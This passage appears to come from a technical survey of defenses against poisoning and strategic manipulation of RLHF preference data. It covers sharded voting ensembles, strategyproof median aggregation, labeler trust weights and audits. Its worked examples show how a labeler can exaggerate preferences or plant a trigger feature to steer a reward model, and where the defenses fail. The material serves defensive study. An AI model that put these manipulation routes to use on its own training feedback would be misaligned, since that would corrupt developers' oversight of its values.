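Members trained on smaller shards are weaker. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They also tested their version for label attacks, which splits only the labels and has all members share features learned from the unlabeled photographs. "Changes tolerated" is the number of changes that at least half of the test images could withstand while keeping their correct labels. For the shared-feature version, these changes are label flips.

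| Shards | Member accuracy | Vote accuracy | Changes tolerated | Member accuracy, shared features | Vote accuracy, shared features | Flips tolerated, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 | 89% | 91% | 25 |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 | 86% | 90% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none | 76% | 89% | 392 |

Without shared features, increasing the number of shards from 50 to 250 lowered both accuracy and protection, because the members became too weak to agree. With shared features, protection rose 16-fold between 50 and 1,000 shards, and the vote lost only two points of accuracy. Reward models resemble the case with shared features, since they start from a pretrained language model that already represents text well. But the guarantee doesn't cover anything the members share, including the pretrained model.

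Good features help so much because they reduce the number of comparisons each member needs to be accurate. If a member needs n comparisons, N comparisons support N/n members, and a vote among them can tolerate at most about N/(2n) changes. Halving n therefore doubles the possible protection. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and the members use the most data-efficient learning method, no defense can beat this kind of voting by more than a constant factor.

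Developers who mainly want accuracy would choose few members. Barla and colleagues' theory recommends the smallest ensemble that is reliably cautious, and in a small simulation, an ensemble of three learned faster than larger ones. But a vote among three or four members can certify an answer against only one change to the training data.

At the other extreme, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 shards of 100 examples each. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to force a different valid tool call. Strong certificates can also reflect weak learning. In their experiments with preference data, later parts of answers were easier to certify because the models defaulted to stock refusals, which were more common with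 smaller shards.

Training adds little computation, because each member sees only its own share of the data. By training four members in parallel, Barla and colleagues cut the time for one pass over the data from 3.6 hours to 0.9. The extra computation comes mainly from generating answers. Ghitu and Wicker needed 150 seconds per answer to run 500 models one after another on a single GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model, although enough parallel hardware would remove the delay. On a standard set of 805 prompts, the exact version of PEPO took about 80 hours, and the token-by-token version took about 1.25. A reward ensemble does not slow down answers for users, because its members run only during training, but every response the policy writes in training then needs K scores instead of one.

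## Giving each labeler a separate reward model

A developer can train a separate reward model on each labeler's preference data, where a labeler is a single person or a group such as one vendor's staff. A dishonest labeler then corrupts only one member of the ensemble. But honest labelers also want different things, and one who knows how the developer combines the models may exaggerate their preferences to get more of what they want.

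*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of incentives. Each of K labelers judges n pairs of responses the developer has chosen. A labeler's true reward for a response is a weighted sum of d known features, but the labeler may answer as if they had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across labelers. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by answering falsely, whatever the others do.

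### How one labeler can steer the result

One existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, fits a reward model for each labeler and maximizes a cautious estimate of their average. With enough data, this estimate approaches the plain average, so labelers can shift the result by exaggerating their preferences.

The following numbers adapt an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues. Response A has 10 units of feature 1. Response B has 0.1 units of feature 2 and 10.1 units of feature 3. Four labelers value only feature 1, at one point per unit, a fifth values only feature 2 at the same rate, and nobody values feature 3. If everyone answers honestly, A wins 40 points to 0.1. If the fifth labeler answers as though feature 3 were worth four points per unit, B gets 40.4 points and wins. The fifth labeler gains 0.1 points, and each of the others loses 10.

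The labeler can do this using only ordinary choices between responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference, so someone who chooses the response with more of feature 3 in 98% of comparisons appears to care four times as much about the difference as someone who chooses it in 73%.

Rescaling every labeler's weights to the same overall length would stop this attack, because B would then get only 10.1 points, but it doesn't stop a milder one. Suppose A has half a unit each of features 1 and 2, while B has three-quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. One labeler values only feature 1 and another only feature 2, each at one point per unit. If both answer honestly, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises the first labeler's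 true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. With rescaled weights, B still wins, by 0.53 to 0.50.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler. Suppose the second labeler now values both features at half a point per unit. With honest answers, A gives both labelers 0.5, while B gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.375, so A has the better minimum. After the lie, the first labeler appears to get nothing from A, and the method switches to B. If the policy may mix the two responses, it gives B about 57% of the time, which still raises the first labeler's average reward from 0.5 to 0.64.

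### The price of removing every incentive to lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with K labelers, any fully strategyproof method can fall short of the best possible average reward by at least (K − 1)/K, on a scale where a labeler's favorite response is worth 1. With five labelers, the shortfall can be at least 0.8.

The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting. A rule that no voter can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose only between two fixed candidates. If such a rule uses chance, it must be a lottery over rules of these two kinds.

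Suppose each of five labelers has a favorite response worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all five share a second choice worth 0.99. Choosing one labeler's favorite gives an average reward of 0.2, while choosing the shared response gives 0.99. A rule limited to two fixed responses may be unable to choose the shared one.

This is a worst case over every possible set of preferences and responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by restricting the problem and accepting a small remaining incentive to lie. Their method relies on the median.

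### What a minority can do to a median

The earlier scores (1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9) have a median of 1.0. The table shows how far an attacker can move this median by choosing which members to corrupt and setting their scores to any value.

| Corrupted members | Highest possible median | Lowest possible median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 of 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 of 5 | no limit | no limit |

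If fewer than half the members are corrupted, at least one honest score is at or above the median and at least one is at or below it, so the median stays within the range of the honest scores. But a single corrupted member can raise or lower the mean without limit, and can lower the minimum just as far.

With β = 0.1, moving the median by 0.1 changes a response's odds by a factor of 2.7, and moving it by 0.2 changes them by a factor of 7.4. The same limits apply to an attacker who lowers the scores of competing responses. But the median gives less protection when the honest members disagree more. If their scores for a response range over five points, two corrupted members may be able to move the median by several points. The members also need a common zero point, as they do for the minimum.

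### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to feature weights instead of finished scores. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward to each labeler's comparisons by maximum likelihood, which gives a list of estimated weights θ̂ᵢ.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that are reasonably consistent with that labeler's data. Its size is proportional to √((d + log(K/δ))/n), where δ is the accepted chance of failure, and it is wider in directions that the comparisons reveal little about.
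3. Take one list of weights from each labeler's set and find the median weight for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination produces a set of median rewards.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest average reward over that set is as high as possible.

When labelers' data are pooled, poisoned examples can lower the estimated uncertainty about the attacker's feature. Separate confidence sets avoid this problem. Suppose a trigger appears only in one labeler's comparisons, and that labeler's data put its weight between 3 and 4. With some regularization, the other four labelers' sets might run from −1 to 1. The median weight can then be anything from −1 to 1, so the cautious policy assumes the trigger lowers the reward by one point. To make the trigger raise the reward, the attacker needs to control three of the five labelers. An honest labeler who is the only one to understand a useful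 feature faces the same obstacle.

The guarantee against lying depends on what Kleine Buening and colleagues call the hyperrectangle condition, which requires that policies can set the average amount of each feature independently, anywhere between a lower and an upper limit. The best policy for a known set of weights then raises every feature with a positive weight to its upper limit and lowers every feature with a negative weight to its lower limit. Only the sign of each median weight matters, so the labelers in effect decide each feature by majority vote. A labeler who likes a feature can do no more for it than report a positive weight, because exaggerating that weight has no effect.

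Without the hyperrectangle condition, a labeler can gain by lying. Suppose there are three labelers, and the policy can write only a short plain answer or a long answer with an advertisement. Two labelers give advertisements a weight of −0.6, and their weights for length are −1 and +1. The third labeler wants the advertisement and gives it +1, with 0 for length. The median weights are −0.6 for advertisements and 0 for length, so the plain answer wins. If the third labeler claims to value length at +1, the median for length becomes 1, and the long answer with the advertisement wins with a score of 0.4. Under the hyperrectangle condition, the policy could also write a long answer without the advertisement. That answer would score 1 and win, so the third labeler would gain nothing by lying.

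Language models can vary many features independently, such as length and advertising, but not all of them. An answer can't list ten examples and also be very short. A KL penalty restricts the model further, because some combinations of features incur a large penalty.

### What the guarantees cover

If the developer knew each labeler's reported weights exactly, honest answers would always be a labeler's best choice under the hyperrectangle condition. With limited data, estimation errors can change the sign of a median and leave some room for manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that labeler i can gain at most a constant times

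κᵢ √((d + log(K/δ))/n).

The coverage term κᵢ is large if labeler i's comparisons provide little information about the features of some policy that training could produce. It has to account for every such policy because a false report could push training toward any of them. A labeler can't change κᵢ, since it depends on the response pairs, not the labels. A vendor that writes its own responses could change it, so the developer should choose the pairs. If κᵢ stays fixed, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain.

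A separate bound limits how far the policy's average reward falls below the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

√(d/K) + K κ* √(d/n),

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. The first term is the cost of using a median when the goal is an average, and it falls as the number of labelers grows. The second is estimation error, which grows with K if each labeler contributes a fixed number of comparisons. With κ* = 1 and equal constants, the two terms are equal when n = K³. A dataset of 40,000 comparisons would then support about 14 labelers with nearly 2,900 comparisons each.

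The first term shrinks only if labelers' preferences are spread fairly symmetrically. Suppose 60% of labelers dislike a feature slightly, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% want it badly, with a weight of +1. The mean weight is +0.34, but the median stays near −0.1 however many labelers the developer adds. The proof assumes that the median approaches the mean, which is false here. The term disappears when all labelers have the same true preferences. That case is the closest to a developer worried about a single poisoner.

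All these results assume that rewards are weighted sums of features the developer already knows. For reward models, those features would come from a shared pretrained network, and the proofs do not cover tampering with that network.

Strategyproofness is also a narrower guarantee than safety from poisoning. It means that a labeler gains little by exaggerating. A labeler paid by a seller to promote a product can still report that preference openly, and the method counts it as one opinion among K. Stopping the advertisement depends instead on the majority vote on each feature, which works if most of the other labelers dislike the advertisement.

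### Learning which labelers to trust

A median gives every labeler the same standing, even one who is wrong on every comparison. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, instead learn a trust weight αᵢ for each labeler together with one reward R that all of them share. The probability that labeler i prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(αᵢ (R(y₁) − R(y₂))).

Training tends to raise αᵢ when a labeler's answers agree with the current reward and to move it toward zero when they look random. If the answers consistently contradict the reward, αᵢ becomes negative, which turns the reversed labels into useful evidence. The method doesn't need any two labelers to judge the same pair. On four simulated robot-control tasks, it outperformed two methods that try to handle unreliable comparisons one at a time, as well as PEBBLE, a standard method that treats all labelers alike.

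Reversing the sign of R and of every αᵢ leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so the data fit equally well whether the majority labels honestly and the minority reverses its labels or the other way around. Training starts with a reward of zero and equal trust in every labeler, so the larger group determines the sign of R. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, Hosseini and colleagues recovered the right sign in about 99% of settings.

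A labeler who poisons selectively would be harder to catch than one who reverses every answer. Someone who answers 95% of comparisons honestly and lies only about one product would still get a positive αᵢ, and the false answers would count along with the true ones, because a single trust weight per labeler can't vary by subject.

Other methods also look for agreement. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and prioritizes comparisons with high consensus. *COBRA*, a system that filters feedback before training, separates sources into trusted and suspicious groups. It gives trusted feedback more influence when that feedback converges, and follows the group with lower variance when conditions are unstable. In its product demonstration, the reported accuracy with corrupted feedback was 73% with COBRA and 48% without protection.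 The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters.

Treating low variance as a sign of honesty is risky, because attackers who coordinate their answers can agree perfectly while honest labelers differ. *COBRA* also uses trusted anchors, and its results against a coordinated group would probably depend on how the developer chose those anchors.

### When most labelers are wrong

Methods based on consensus stop working when about half of the feedback is biased. In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each evaluator's reliability from agreement with the others, on a simulated problem with ten possible actions. The method worked well when 20% of evaluators were biased, made more mistakes at 40% and collapsed at 60%. At 80%, it did as badly as plain averaging.

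Their alternative is to check evaluators against a few facts that the developer can verify. At each check, the method multiplies an evaluator's weight by exp(−η|y − z|), where y is the evaluator's score, z is the verified value and η sets how quickly the weight falls as the error grows.

In one test, an agent moved around a grid containing a goal worth 20 points, lava worth −50 and a "candy" square worth almost nothing. Four-fifths of the evaluators scored the candy at +10 and the lava at only −1. Agents trained on the mean or median of the scores went to the candy. The new method was given the true value of lava, so it could detect each biased evaluator's 49-point error on a lava square. With η = 0.5, one such error multiplies an evaluator's weight by exp(−24.5), which is practically zero. The agent then learned to reach the goal.

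The check worked because the evaluators who lied about the candy also lied about the lava. If they had scored the lava correctly, the check would not have flagged them.

Ghasemi and Crowley also prove that evaluators can keep their influence only if their bias stays below about 2σ, where σ is the typical error of the check and of an honest evaluator. They regard a bias that small as effectively harmless, but a policy with a weak KL penalty can amplify it. With σ = 0.5, evaluators holding 80% of the weight could add 0.8 points to a response's reward. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, this would multiply the response's odds by about 3,000.

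*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) argues that evaluators who lie only about some subjects present a deeper problem. Suppose ten evaluators agree on everything except vaccine questions, where five prefer answer A and five prefer answer B. Either the five who prefer A are honest and A is better, or the five who prefer B are honest and B is better. The feedback is identical in both cases, so a method that uses only this feedback must choose A equally often in both, and in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Collecting more feedback of the same kind or combining it in a better way doesn't help.

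A hostile majority creates the same uncertainty. If seven evaluators prefer A and three prefer B, you can't tell from the feedback alone whether the seven or the three are honest. Ghasemi and Crowley's printed proof uses a construction in which the feedback differs between the two cases, but the even split is enough to show that some disputes can't be settled from feedback alone.

The missing information has to come from outside audits that reveal whether a response was really good. Ghasemi and Crowley use occasional audits to learn which kinds of prompts each evaluator can be trusted on. Between audits, their method weights each score by how much it has learned to trust that evaluator on that kind of prompt. In their experiments, it found the true reward when 80% of evaluators were hostile, while taking the median did worse than the simplest baseline. The theory assumes that a fairly simple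 boundary separates the prompts on which an evaluator is honest from the rest, and that audits identify honest scores more often than chance.

Audits help only when they include disputed prompts. If the developer audits 1% of prompts at random and 1% of prompts are disputed, about one prompt in 10,000 is both disputed and audited. For a trigger that appears in one prompt in 10,000, only about one prompt in a million both contains the trigger and is audited. A developer with a separate reward model for each labeler can find more disputed prompts by auditing those on which the models disagree most, although this misses any corruption that all the labelers share.
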